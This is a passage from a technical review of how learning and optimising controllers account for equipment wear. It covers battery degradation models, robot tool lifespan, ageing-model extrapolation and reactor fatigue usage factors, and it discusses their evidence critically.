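Kwon and Zhu state that these costs add up to the full rainflow damage, but the sum falls slightly short. Under the damage formula, a swing of depth δ causes α × exp(β × δ) of damage. The step costs start from zero and add up to α × (exp(β × δ) − 1), so they leave out a fixed amount α for every swing. This omission matters because β is only 1.3 in their tests. At that value, the first section's shallow schedule, with eight 10% cycles, causes 3.2 times the damage of the deep one under the full formula, but only 0.6 times as much under the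 step costs. A controller trained on the step costs could therefore learn to prefer the schedule that the full formula rates as worse.

Kwon and Zhu simulated a battery that stored 200 kWh and could charge or discharge at up to 120 kW. They trained the controller on seven days of Texas electricity prices and PJM regulation signals, then tested it on 60 days. They compared it with a learning controller that used a flat charge for wear, recalculated from the total damage in its most recent run. Both controllers had some information about wear, so the test compares an accurate description of wear with a crude one.

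The controller with memory earned a higher total reward on 44 of the 60 days, and on 49 when Kwon and Zhu doubled the damage coefficient α. Most of the advantage came from lower battery damage, with little change in electricity costs or regulation penalties. The size of the advantage is less certain because the published averages are inconsistent. With the doubled coefficient, the average advantage over all the days is given as 176.51, higher than the 172.79 given for the winning days alone. The separate averages for winning and losing days imply an overall average of about 117.

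Wear was known in this test because the program could calculate it from the battery's charge. The controllers were trained and tested in the same simulator, and their scores included the kind of damage cost that only one of them had trained on.

### A proxy reward for a battery fleet

Srinivasa and colleagues judge the finished controller by its full rainflow count but use the same step cost as a proxy for that count, so the two measures can disagree.

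Their simulated fleet consists of two batteries that must jointly follow a regulation signal as far as their limits allow. The controller only divides the work between them, so it cannot reduce wear by ignoring the signal. They compare the controller with two simpler rules. The naive rule splits the work in proportion to capacity, regardless of wear. The greedy rule picks the split with the best proxy reward for the next step only.

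The main test uses about 13 days of PJM's fast regulation signal, recorded in 2013. The table gives the combined damage to both batteries for three of the 11 pairs of capacities.

| Capacities | Naive rule | Greedy rule | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 20 | 0.0154 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.0172 | 0.0108 | 0.0093 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.0151 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |

For the largest pair, the greedy rule reduced damage by 42% and the learning controller by 55%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any step-by-step measure of wear, and learning to plan ahead added less. For four of the 11 pairs, the learning controller caused the same damage as the greedy rule, and for one it caused slightly more.

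A test with an artificial four-value signal shows that a better proxy reward can come with more damage. The greedy rule earned a better proxy reward than the naive rule for all nine pairs of capacities, but it caused more rainflow damage for seven of them. For one pair, the learning controller had the best training reward of the three and also caused the most damage.

Wear was again known, because the program could calculate it from the charge. The full rainflow count is a stricter test than the training reward, but training and evaluation used the same simulator and the same 13-day recording, so the results do not show how the controller would perform on a signal it had not trained on.

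### The 45% cut in battery life

Neither of the battery studies discussed so far compares two learning controllers that differ only in whether they have information about wear. A study from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory comes closer. In *Learning-Based Dispatch for Optimal Energy Storage Operation Considering Degradation Effects*, Das, Kim and Wu (2025) train a controller on a battery model that includes loss of life, loss of capacity and falling efficiency. They also restrict the controller's commands during training to make exploration safer.

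The controller reportedly preserved the battery's expected lifespan, whereas control without the life-loss model, which ignores wear, shortened it by 45%. With that reduction, a battery expected to last ten years would last five and a half, wearing about 1.8 times as fast.

Das and colleagues also report 1.6 times greater cost savings, but relative to a different baseline, a controller that assumed constant charging and discharging efficiency. This comparison does not show that protecting the battery's life produced the extra savings. The 45% figure refers to expected lifespan and depends on the accuracy of the ageing model, since they did not run a battery to the end of its life in the case studies.

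A controller may be able to achieve gains of this size without learning. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* reports that its threshold rule made a simulated battery last up to four times as long and raised revenue by up to 30%.

### An industrial process with hidden fatigue

Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, offer a test problem for learning controllers in which saving money causes fatigue. They based its difficulties on experience with gas and wind turbines, but it does not model any real machine. The controller adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, while an outside demand p changes the conditions. Its reward at each step is

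reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue.

Consumption is mostly operating cost, which depends on velocity v, gain g and demand:

operating cost = exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g) / 100).

Fatigue starts from a basic value that falls as velocity and gain rise:

basic fatigue = max(0, 30,000 / (5v + 100) − 0.01g²).

With demand at 50 and gain at zero, the two formulas give these values:

| Velocity | Operating cost | Basic fatigue |
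|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 300 |
| 50 | 20 | 86 |
| 100 | 148 | 50 |

A controller that minimised only operating cost would set velocity to zero, which causes six times as much basic fatigue as full velocity. Both settings are within the permitted range of 0 to 100.

The controller can observe fatigue but not the two variables that determine when it will surge. Under some settings, random disturbances push these hidden variables up. Once one passes 1.2, it can grow by 10% per step, and fatigue jumps to a higher level. In a sample run with random actions, a hidden variable began to grow after about 80 steps, and fatigue jumped at around step 100. The controller may use its past readings to infer that a surge is coming.

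This is a good test of whether a controller can balance operating cost against fatigue. It is more limited as a test of lifetime wear, because fatigue is a penalty for each step rather than a running total, and the controller can reset the hidden variables by choosing suitable settings. Fatigue also responds immediately to a change in velocity, while the change in operating cost appears five to nine steps later. In most of the equipment described so far, by contrast, the savings come first and the damage becomes visible much later.

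Hein and colleagues built the conflict into the benchmark but did not test it by comparing controllers with and without the fatigue term. In the training set-up they consider most realistic, a program learns from records of a safe but imperfect controller. The benchmark generates those records and can then be used to evaluate the new controller. They point out that such records contain little information about conditions the old controller avoided, which probably include the most damaging ones.

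### Robot tools tested until they broke

In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) tested their controllers outside the simulator used for training. Their robot arm uses a 3D-printed tool to push a 2 kg cylinder to a target or to press a door handle and pull the door open. Each tool has thick and thin regions, so how long it lasts depends on which part touches the object.

After each simulated attempt, their program estimates wear in four steps:

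1. It divides the tool into small elements and calculates the stress in each one throughout the attempt.
2. It applies rainflow counting to each element's stress history.
3. It uses Miner's rule to calculate the damage D to each element.
4. It takes 1/D − 1 for the most damaged element as the number of further attempts the tool can survive.

If one attempt uses a thousandth of an element's life, the tool can survive 999 more attempts. The controller receives a reward based on the number of remaining attempts only if it completes the task, because otherwise the robot could preserve its tool by never touching the object. The reward arrives at the end of the attempt, so Wu and colleagues spread part of it over the earlier actions. They also rescale the reward against recent successful attempts, since nobody knows in advance how long a given tool could last.

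In simulation, the pushing tools lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long with the lifespan-trained controller as with one trained only to complete the task. Wu and colleagues also trained a controller to minimise the twisting force at the end of the arm. It did poorly with one tool and much worse than the lifespan-trained controller with another, because a small external force can still concentrate stress in a thin region. A tighter limit on force would therefore have been an unreliable way to make the tools last.

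They then copied the trained controllers to a real arm and repeated the tasks until the tools broke, running three trials for each combination. The table shows the average number of completed tasks. They stopped some trials before the tool failed and report these as "over" a given number.

| Task | Trained on the task only | Trained on task and lifespan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 2.0 |
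| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 | over 3.2 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 | over 3.1 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.6 |

This is the strongest evidence in the section that information about wear helps a learning controller, because it comes from tools that actually broke. The tools also tended to break where the simulator had predicted the shortest life. But the simulator overestimated the benefit in at least one case, predicting a 6.5-fold gain for tool 2 on the door when the real gain was 1.6-fold. Part of the gap may come from notches that Wu and colleagues cut into the real tools to make them fail sooner.

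Estimates of wear were available only during training. The robot has no sensor for the stress inside the tool, so it handles a nearly broken tool the same way as a new one. Wu and colleagues suggest a higher-level program that would switch between trained controllers as the tool wears, but that program would need a way to estimate the tool's condition.

### When a machine's durability is hidden

The tool study assumes that the designer knows how much stress the material can take. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, considers a controller that does not know how quickly its own machine wears. (Nociception is the body's sensing of actual or potential damage.) The controller trains on many simulated machines, then operates a single machine for that machine's whole life, with no further training and no direct reading of the machine's durability.

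If M is the machine's remaining integrity, each period of work reduces it according to

M_next = M − d / κ.

Here d is the wear the work would cause in a standard machine, and κ is this machine's wear resistance. A machine with κ = 2 wears half as fast as one with κ = 1. Maass's proposition is that a controller can learn κ only by wearing the machine.

The proof compares two possible values, κ₁ and κ₂. If both machines start in the same condition and do the same work, their integrity differs by approximately

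(1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁) × W,

where W is the sum of d so far. Before any wear, W is zero and the machines look identical. To tell them apart, the difference has to stand out from the sensor noise σ, which requires roughly

W ≥ (z₁ + z₂) × σ / |1/κ₁ − 1/κ₂|.

The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on how many false alarms and missed detections the operator will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, they add up to about 2.5. If κ is either 1 or 2 and the noise is 2% of full integrity, W has to reach 10% to tell the two values apart. By then the weaker machine has lost 10% of its integrity and the stronger one 5%. A controller therefore learns very little about κ from experience that causes almost no wear.

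The conclusion follows closely from the model's assumptions:

- Wear resistance affects only the rate of wear, so no inspection or material test can reveal it beforehand.
- Lost integrity never returns.
- The controller has only a noisy signal of damage, with a calibration that varies from machine to machine.
- Data from other machines reveal the usual range of κ but not the value for this one.

The result depends heavily on the third assumption. With Maass's noisy signal, the controller's readings explain at most 4% of the variation in κ. Without the noise and the calibration differences, the same signal explains 63% to 75%, and Maass accepts that a finer sensor would make it possible to estimate κ. In the example above, a sensor ten times as precise would reduce the weaker machine's loss from 10% to 1%. Under the proposition, learning about durability therefore requires some loss, but that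 loss can be small for equipment with good sensors.

A controller can still respond to damage without estimating κ. In Maass's design, the signal rises with the load of the current activity. The controller stores the signal's strength for each activity and avoids combinations of work whose stored signal is too strong. Memory matters because the signal fades when the damaging work stops. In a simulation of floor layers' knees, a rule that used only the latest signal led to 6.6 returns to the heavy work in a working life, while the rule with memory led to none. Work at full effort ended at age 55.2 on average, compared with 56.2 with the latest signal only and 59.6 with memory.

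Maass also trained reinforcement learning controllers, with and without the signal, on three kinds of simulated machine. The table lists approximate service lives in months, calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Care robot | Rover | Fleet machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 52 | 120 | 75 |
| Fixed caution from the first day | 168 | 301 | 86 |
| Learning controller, no signal | 86 | 84 | 70 |
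| Learning controller, signal and memory | 401 | 151 | 94 |

Equipment run by the learning controller lasted longer with the signal in all three cases, but the benefit varied greatly. The rover's wear is predictable from its load, so a rover run by a fixed cautious rule lasted twice as long as one run by the better learning controller. In the fleet, each machine tolerates one class of work badly, and nobody can tell which until the first incident. A third incident destroys the machine. Controllers with both the signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without memory.

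In a separate test of fixed rules, memory shortened the care robot's service life by 34 months, because the robot could already calculate each activity's load from its motor readings.

In all of these tests, the controllers had no access to the equipment's wear resistance, and they were trained and evaluated in simulation. Maass based some of the numbers on published data, including computer disk drive failure rates for the fleet, but invented the choice of work and its pay. The comparisons are better evidence for the general argument about when a wear signal is useful than for any particular number of months.

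### Controllers already in service

None of these studies put its controller into routine commercial service or documented wear damage caused by a deployed learning controller. The published results from the gas plant and drilling rigs described in the first section do not include measurements of wear, so they do not show whether those controllers caused damage. A controller could save energy and run a plant steadily while shortening the life of a pump or valve, and the damage might not appear for years.

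Cooling systems in large buildings and data centres have a similar problem. Starting a chiller puts extra stress on its motor and compressor, so a controller that switches chillers often to save electricity may wear them out early. A common safeguard is a minimum time between switches. But if a chiller has to run for at least 30 minutes and then rest for at least 30, a controller can still start it 24 times a day. If the chiller was designed for four starts a day, that would use up its permitted starts six times as fast as planned.

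An operator could detect this well before a breakdown. Most control systems already record when equipment switches on and off, so the operator could compare starts and running hours before and after introducing the learning controller. The two periods would need similar weather and cooling demand for a fair comparison.

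## Ageing models used outside the conditions in which they were measured

A controller that accounts for wear needs an ageing model to estimate damage. Engineers fit the model to tests under a limited set of conditions, but the controller then applies it wherever operation looks profitable. Most of the learning controllers in the previous section were trained and evaluated in the same simulator, so their results could not reveal an error in its ageing model.

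The best evidence on such errors comes from lithium-ion batteries, because researchers have run real cells for years and compared the results with predictions. In one experiment a conventional optimiser determined how the cells ran, but no experiment used a learning controller.

### From hot tests to a formula

Battery makers cannot wait ten years to find out how long a new cell lasts. They speed up ageing by storing cells at high temperatures or cycling them without a break, then fit a formula to the results. A common formula for calendar ageing, the loss of capacity in a cell at rest, is

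Q = 100% − a × t^b.

Q is the remaining capacity and t is the storage time. Engineers fit a and b to the tests. The factor a depends on temperature through the Arrhenius law. Cloos, Langer and colleagues describe this as the common approach to temperature in such models in *Challenges of Predicting Temperature Dependent Capacity Loss*. In theory, b should be 0.5 when the main cause is a film growing on the graphite electrode, because the film slows its own growth as it thickens.

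The forecast depends heavily on b. A cell that loses 2% of its capacity in the first year reaches a 10% loss after 25 years if b is 0.5, eight and a half years if b is 0.75, and five years if b is 1. Six months into the test, the highest and lowest predicted losses differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of insights*, checked the formula against 232 commercial cells of eight types, stored for up to 13 years. They counted a 10% loss of capacity as the end of life. For one type of Panasonic cell stored half full, a fit to the results at 45 °C and 60 °C predicted a life of 128 weeks at 24 °C, but the measured life was 231 weeks. Temperature also affected similar cells from the same manufacturer differently, so a formula fitted to one product may not suit another with the same chemistry.

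Cui, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Calendar Aging Across Commercial Lithium-Ion Cell Chemistries*, used these data to compare predictions inside and outside the tested range. They fitted models at two temperatures and predicted the cells' life at a third. The conventional formula had a typical error of 18 weeks at 45 °C, which is between the other two temperatures, and 265 weeks at 24 °C, which is below them. A neural network that also received the first 2% of each cell's capacity loss still had an error of 251 weeks at 24 °C. Cui and colleagues had to extrapolate the end of life for cells that had not reached it. Some increase in error is also natural because cells last much longer at 24 °C, but an error of about five years is large for anyone planning a replacement.

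Cycling adds more variables, including the depth of each cycle, the charging rate and the average charge. Testing five levels of each of these three and of temperature would involve 625 combinations, or 1,875 cells at three cells per combination. *Aging Matrix Visualizes Complexity of Battery Aging Across Hundreds of Cycling Protocols* came closer to that coverage than most studies, but all its cells came from a newly bought Tesla Model 3, so the results describe one type of cell. Many ageing models are based on far fewer tests, yet an optimiser can choose any of the 625 combinations or any values in between.

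### Why the lowest prediction is usually too low

Suppose a controller can run a machine in ten different ways, or regimes, and each does exactly 1.0 unit of damage a year. The ageing model predicts each regime's damage with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average the ten predictions are right, but the controller picks the lowest one. The lowest of ten such values lies 1.54 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the chosen regime has a predicted damage of about

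1 − 1.54 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69.

The machine still wears at 1.0. If its owner expected it to last 20 years on the basis of that prediction, it would last about 14. The error grows with the number of regimes that the controller compares:

| Regimes compared | Average lowest prediction | True damage divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.8 |

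Choosing the regime with the lowest predicted damage can still be worthwhile, because true damage differs between regimes. If true damage also varies across the ten regimes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the regime the controller chooses has a predicted damage of about 0.56 and a true damage of about 0.78. It is less damaging than the average regime, but only by about half as much as predicted.

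The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of a large search. Similar regimes tend to share errors, so comparing 1,000 slight variations is more like comparing a few dozen separate regimes, or fewer. If the model misjudges every regime by the same amount, the error does not affect the choice, although the forecast is still wrong.

Untested conditions make the problem worse because prediction errors are larger there. Suppose ten regimes all have a true damage of 1.0, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the five well-tested regimes and 0.4 for the five untested ones. The lowest prediction then averages 0.94 among the tested regimes and 0.53 among the untested ones. An optimiser will therefore usually choose an untested regime, even though it does as much damage as the others.

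### Cells that outlasted the standard test

Errors in an ageing model can also make a controller too cautious. In the standard laboratory test of a car battery, a cell discharges at a constant current, recharges and repeats. In a 2024 *Nature Energy* study, Alexis Geslin and colleagues compared this test with discharge profiles closer to real driving, including some based on driving data. They tested 92 commercial cells for more than two years with four types of profile, according to Stanford University's *Existing EV batteries may last up to 40% longer than expected* (2024). The more closely a profile resembled driving, the longer the cells lasted.

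Cells discharged with varying current lasted up to 38% longer than those discharged with constant current, Tech Brew (2024) reports. DRIVEN Car Guide's *Harder, better, faster, longer?* adds that the tests covered 47 discharge patterns and counted cycles until a cell fell to 85% of its capacity. InsideEVs gives approximate counts for two average discharge rates. When a full discharge took two hours, cells with varying current lasted for more than 1,600 full cycles and cells with constant current for fewer than 1,400. When it took ten hours, the counts were about 1,250 and just under 1,000. These examples imply gains of roughly 15% and 25%, so the 38% maximum is not typical.

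The slower discharge gave fewer cycles partly because cells also age with time. A thousand ten-hour discharges take 10,000 hours, while 1,400 two-hour discharges take 2,800. Geslin told Stanford University that time matters more than cycling for private cars, which are parked most of the time.

The experimenters also used machine learning to separate the effects of different features of the profiles. To their surprise, short, sharp accelerations were correlated with slower ageing. A controller whose model was fitted to constant-current tests might restrict such bursts and lose performance for no benefit. However, the result is only a correlation, found in one type of commercial cell. The profiles also varied mainly in how the cells discharged, so the experiment does not justify faster charging.

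### A year of trading with two ageing models

Reniers, Mulder and Howey (2020), in *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models*, ran real cells on three schedules that an optimiser had calculated with different ageing models. The schedules were for using a battery to buy electricity at low prices and sell it at high prices, based on Belgian prices from 2014. They tested two cells on each schedule at 25 °C and collected 347 days of data.

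The simple model calculated wear from the amount of energy moved and the maximum power. It had no term for the state of charge or for ageing at rest. The physical model simulated how lithium moves inside the cell and how the film on the graphite grows. One schedule used the simple model to maximise revenue and ignored wear. A second used it to maximise revenue minus wear, and the experimenters also kept those cells between 10% and 90% charge. The third used the physical model to maximise revenue minus wear and could use the cell's full range.

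| Schedule | Capacity lost in a year, predicted / measured | Revenue per kWh of capacity, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, wear ignored | 11.9% / 14.4% | €19.4 / €11.7 |
| Simple model, wear counted | 3.4% / 2.5% | €9.6 / €9.4 |
| Physical model, wear counted | 2.0% / 1.7% | €11.5 / €11.0 |

The physical model's schedule earned 17% more than the schedule from the simple model that counted wear, and the cells lost 30% less capacity. It often charged the cells only partly, and it almost always emptied them before a rest. In the test data that Reniers and colleagues used, 16 hours at full charge did about as much damage as one complete cycle, but the simple model assigned no wear to those hours.

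The schedule that ignored wear had the largest errors. The simple model left out the cell's voltage limits, so the optimiser scheduled full power until the cell was full. The real cells reached their voltage limits earlier and had to charge more slowly, which left revenue 40% below the prediction. Wear was about a fifth higher than predicted. At the €330 per kilowatt-hour that Reniers and colleagues assumed for lost capacity, the wear cost about four times what the cells earned.

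Both schedules that accounted for wear aged the cells more slowly than predicted. The selection effect would make the cells age faster than predicted, so the models must have overestimated wear by enough to outweigh it. Overestimating wear can still cost an owner money. The simple model predicted a loss of €1.74 per kilowatt-hour for the year, but the cells made a profit of €1.28, which an owner who relied on the prediction might have missed by not buying the battery.

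The comparison does not isolate the effect of the better ageing model, because the cells on the physical model's schedule could also use their full charge range. The optimiser also had every price in advance. Reniers and colleagues estimate that the physical model would raise lifetime revenue by 70%, with the cells lasting 11.7 years instead of 8.2, but they extrapolated from measured capacity losses of about 2% to 20%, assuming that capacity keeps falling in a straight line.

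### Damage that the tests did not produce

An ageing model can badly underestimate wear if a controller causes a kind of damage that did not occur in the tests. Lithium plating is one example. When a cell charges quickly in the cold, lithium can collect as metal on the surface of the graphite instead of moving into it. This reduces capacity, and the metal can grow into needles that short-circuit the cell.

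A model fitted to tests at 25 °C and above describes only damage that slows down in the cold. With an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, the Arrhenius law predicts that a cell at 0 °C ages at 16% of its rate at 25 °C. An optimiser using this model would therefore calculate that fast charging on a freezing morning does little damage, when it may be one of the worst times because of lithium plating. The temperature at which plating becomes the main form of damage can also change as the cell ages, so a charging rate that suited a new cell may later damage it.

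Some cells lose capacity slowly for years and then much faster, and engineers call the turning point the knee. Reniers and colleagues say it usually comes after a cell has fallen to 80% of its original capacity, but Lam and colleagues found knees even in cells that were only in storage. If the cells on the physical model's schedule reached a knee at 10% loss and then lost capacity three times as fast, they would reach 20% loss after 7.8 years instead of 11.7. The first year's data would look the same in both cases.

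The order of events can matter too. Miner's rule adds up the same cycles to the same total in any order, but in many metals, large cycles start cracks that small cycles then extend. One common correction for a part that goes through n₁ cycles of one size and then n₂ of another predicts failure when

(n₁/N₁)^((N₁/N₂)^0.4) + n₂/N₂ = 1.

Suppose a part would survive 1,000 large cycles or 100,000 small ones. After 500 large cycles, Miner's rule predicts another 50,000 small ones, but the corrected formula predicts only about 10,400. If 50,000 small cycles come first, Miner's rule predicts another 500 large ones and the corrected formula predicts about 990.

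Owners usually value this year's revenue more than revenue in ten years' time, so an optimiser may choose the more damaging order and schedule the hardest use first. The schedule may then depend on later years of gentle use that the component will no longer survive. Hard use early on is not always more damaging, though, because a single overload can compress the metal at the tip of a crack and slow its growth.

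In transformers, damage that the ageing model was not tested for may be sudden. By the IEC formula for ordinary paper, an hour at 140 °C uses up 128 hours of normal life, or about 0.05% of a 30-year total. An optimiser might readily allow that much ageing to get through a period of high demand. But if the paper is moist, some of the water can turn to vapour and form gas bubbles, which insulate much less well than oil, so the transformer could fail within that hour. The risk begins at roughly 140 °C for paper with about 2% moisture, and at lower temperatures for wetter paper. The formula describes a gradual loss of strength and has no term for bubbles. Reactor engineers similarly found that fatigue curves measured in air overestimated the life of metal in hot water.

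### Keeping the controller to tested conditions

The simplest remedy is to forbid operation outside the tested conditions. The controller needs a list of tested combinations, or a measure of how far a proposed action is from the nearest one, because separate limits on each variable can allow untested combinations. If engineers tested only fast charging at 25 °C and slow charging at 5 °C, for example, separate limits on temperature and charging rate would still allow fast charging at 5 °C. The tested range is also limited in time, since a one-year test of new cells covers little of what happens to cells in their eighth year.

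Reniers and colleagues' limits on charge, combined with the cost they assigned to wear, reduced revenue by 20% compared with ignoring wear, but cut capacity loss from 14.4% to 2.5% a year. At their price for lost capacity, that was worth the lost revenue. But the physical model's schedule earned more and lost less capacity, while using parts of the charge range that the fixed limits ruled out.

Fixed limits may also reduce wear mainly by reducing use. Reniers and colleagues conclude that cells run within fixed limits lost as much capacity per cycle as cells run for revenue alone, so they would last longer in time but not complete more cycles. However, the study's extrapolated lifetimes, 3,150 cycles for the limited cells and 1,980 for those run for revenue alone, suggest that the limits did reduce wear per cycle somewhat.

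### Adding a penalty for uncertainty

Instead of forbidding untested regimes, a designer can make them more expensive. The controller then minimises

predicted damage + c × standard deviation of the prediction,

where c sets the degree of caution. In the example with five tested and five untested regimes, setting c to 1 raises the lowest untested prediction from 0.53 to 0.93 on average and the lowest tested one from 0.94 to 0.99. The controller would still tend to choose an untested regime. With c at 2 the averages are 1.33 and 1.04, and it would usually choose a tested one.

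If all the predictions are equally uncertain, the penalty adds the same amount to each, so it makes the forecast less optimistic but does not change the choice.

A penalty on uncertainty also discourages regimes that would have turned out well. Before Geslin and colleagues ran their tests, a cautious controller would have treated driving-like discharge as more uncertain than constant current, although it turned out to make the cells last longer. An owner who avoids uncertain regimes also doesn't collect the data that would reduce the penalty.

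The method also depends on a realistic estimate of uncertainty, often made by fitting several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. If none of the models includes lithium plating, they will all predict that fast charging on a freezing morning is safe, and the penalty for uncertainty will be too small.

### Modelling the cause of the damage

A physical model has a better chance of working in new conditions because it represents the process that causes the wear. Reniers and colleagues fitted theirs to standard laboratory tests, and its error on the trading schedule was 19% of the measured capacity loss, compared with 40% for the simple model on its wear-counting schedule. They argue that a machine learning model would have needed data from similar trading to do as well. Cui and colleagues' results support the general concern about extrapolation, since their neural network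 failed at 24 °C. However, the conventional formula failed too, and they did not test a physical model.

Physical models take more computing, which matters if a controller has to plan for thousands of cells. Reniers and colleagues also note that using one would require cell suppliers, system builders and the companies that schedule the battery to work together more closely.

A physical model covers only the causes of ageing that its designers include. The model Reniers and colleagues used describes the growth of the film on the graphite but not lithium plating or cracking. This was reasonable for their cells at 25 °C, but the same schedule could be a poor choice for other cells or conditions. For example, the schedule almost always emptied the cells before a rest. Some cells have silicon in the graphite electrode, and repeated deep discharge can crack it because silicon swells and shrinks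 most when the charge is low.

### Measuring wear during operation

Regular capacity checks compare the model with the equipment. Reniers and colleagues interrupted their experiment once a month to charge and discharge each cell fully three times. At the rate they used, a check takes at least nine hours. The monthly checks also add 36 full cycles a year, about 9% of the number that cells on the simple model's wear-counting schedule completed. A commercial operator could reduce both the time and the added cycling by running one cycle per check, but the measurement would be less reliable.

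Capacity checks can take months to reveal faster wear. The cells on the physical model's schedule lost about 0.14% of their capacity a month. If that rate doubles and each check has a standard error of 0.5%, the extra loss takes about ten months to reach two standard errors of the difference between two checks. Part of the measured change may also be reversible, because lithium moves slowly into and out of the edges of the graphite that extend beyond the other electrode. Lam and colleagues cite a study in which this movement affected the results for the first year of storage.

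Even accurate checks do not give a reliable forecast early on. Lam and colleagues fitted their formula to a growing series of measurements at 24 °C. They needed almost five years of measurements, or 90% of the time to the end of life, to predict 90% of the cells' lifetimes within half a year. For one cell, the forecast was at first more than two years too short and later four years too long. Capacity and electrical resistance also changed largely independently, so a battery could pass a capacity check and still be unable to deliver its rated power.

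Checks correct the selection effect for the regime in use. In the ten-regime example, a fresh measurement of the chosen regime averages 1.0, however low the original prediction was. But if the controller updates only that figure, it will usually switch to the regime with the next-lowest prediction. That prediction averages 0.80, which is also too low, so the controller could go through several regimes before its forecast matched the wear. It is better to use each check to correct the whole model and to limit how often the controller may change regime.

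### Trying a new schedule on a few units

An owner can also test a new schedule on part of a fleet before using it everywhere. This limits the loss if the ageing model is wrong, but delays any benefit for the other units.

A trial with few units can easily miss a rare failure. If a schedule causes early failure in 1% of units, a trial of 100 units has a 63% chance of including at least one that fails early, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 units. Reniers and colleagues tested two cells per schedule, which was enough to show a large difference in average wear but would probably have missed a rare failure.

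A short trial can also miss late damage and seasonal damage. Three summer months would not reveal lithium plating in the cold, and a year with new cells would probably end before any knee. Including some heavily worn units would reveal late problems sooner. The owner could also keep the trial units more worn than the rest of the fleet. If they start a year earlier and wear at the same rate, each problem should appear in them about a year sooner, which gives the owner time to change the schedule if someone is still measuring them.

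## Lifetime limits already in force for reactors and airliners

Nuclear plants and airlines have worked under limits on accumulated damage for decades. US reactor operators must show that repeated heating and cooling will not wear out the metal that contains the coolant, and airlines must retire an aircraft after a set number of flights or hours unless someone proves that it can safely continue. The evidence in this section comes from US regulations, regulators' guidance and accident findings, none of which involve a learning controller.

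### Adding up a reactor's transients

Reactor pipes and vessels expand as they heat up and shrink as they cool. The temperature is never quite even through the thickness of the metal, so each change stresses it. Engineers call these events transients, and they include startups, emergency shutdowns and injections of cold water.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the design code for these components. A review plan from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, explains that the code requires a fatigue analysis of the most important ones, based on the number of transients that engineers expect. The result is the cumulative usage factor, which must stay below one. The engineering consultancy Becht describes the calculation in Becht's *Environmentally-Assisted Fatigue (EAF) in Nuclear Power Plants*:

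1. Engineers list the transients, with the pressures and temperatures in each one and the number they expect.
2. A computer model of the component turns those pressures and temperatures into stresses.
3. The ASME fatigue curve gives N, the number of times the metal may endure each stress.
4. Engineers apply Miner's rule, adding up n/N for all the transients, where n is the expected number of each.

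Engineers draw up the list before the plant runs. The table shows the sum for a pipe connection with three kinds of transient, using illustrative numbers.

| Transient | Expected in 40 years | Allowed by the curve | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up and cool-down | 200 | 2,000 | 0.10 |
| Emergency shutdown | 400 | 8,000 | 0.05 |
| Cold-water injection | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.40 |

The 50 injections use up more of the connection's life than the other 600 events together. A limit on the total number of transients would therefore protect it poorly.

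The full method also combines transients. If one kind pulls the metal to a stress of +60 units and another pushes it to −50, engineers assume that one follows the other and count a swing of 110. Because this assumes a damaging order of events, they do not need to know the real order.

Metal can reach a usage factor of one without cracking, because ASME set its original curve below the average test result, by a factor of 2 on stress or 20 on cycles, whichever was stricter. The margin covers differences between a small, polished test piece and a real component.

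### What hot water does to the margin

ASME based that curve on tests in air. Metal lasted fewer cycles in later tests in reactor water, and the reduction depended on the type of metal, the temperature, the oxygen in the water and how fast the metal stretched. Slow stretching generally uses up more life per cycle because the water has longer to act. A plant that slows its temperature changes to reduce stress therefore gains less than expected from the air tests.

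Engineers correct for this with a factor F, the metal's life in air at room temperature divided by its life in reactor water. The corrected usage is

U = F₁ × n₁/N₁ + F₂ × n₂/N₂ + F₃ × n₃/N₃.

Suppose F is 3 for the slow start-ups and cool-downs in the example and 2 for the other transients. The usage factor after 40 years becomes 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.90, which is still acceptable. If transients continued at the same rate, it would reach 1.35 after 60 years.

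Argonne National Laboratory did most of the research behind the factor. The NRC first published it in 2007 and announced an update, based on many more tests, in *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (2018). In a guide issued at the same time, the NRC (2018) accepts calculations of this kind for licence renewals and new reactors. The correction may be too strict for some transients. In laboratory tests on stainless steel that reproduced a real sequence of cold and hot shocks, the effect was much smaller than the factor predicted.

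### Counting what the plant actually did

The original calculation uses a forecast, so operators have to compare that forecast with the plant's real history. Many US plants do this under their technical specifications, the operating conditions attached to the licence. According to the NRC's *Issue 166*, the standard technical specifications require operators to track certain transients and monitor fatigue in critical parts of the emergency cooling system. But when the NRC took up fatigue as a general safety issue in 1993, many plants had neither the standard specifications nor any other requirement to monitor fatigue limits.

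Counting needs little new equipment. One method uses about 40 readings that a plant already records, such as coolant temperatures, pressures and valve positions. It ignores changes too small to add noticeably to fatigue.

The count can differ greatly from the forecast. If the example plant goes through 80 start-ups, 100 emergency shutdowns and 10 cold-water injections in its first 40 years, the corrected usage factor is about 0.25 instead of 0.90, and at the same pace it would be 0.37 after 60 years. Real transients are also often milder than those assumed in the design. A component that fails a calculation based on the forecast can therefore pass one based on its history.

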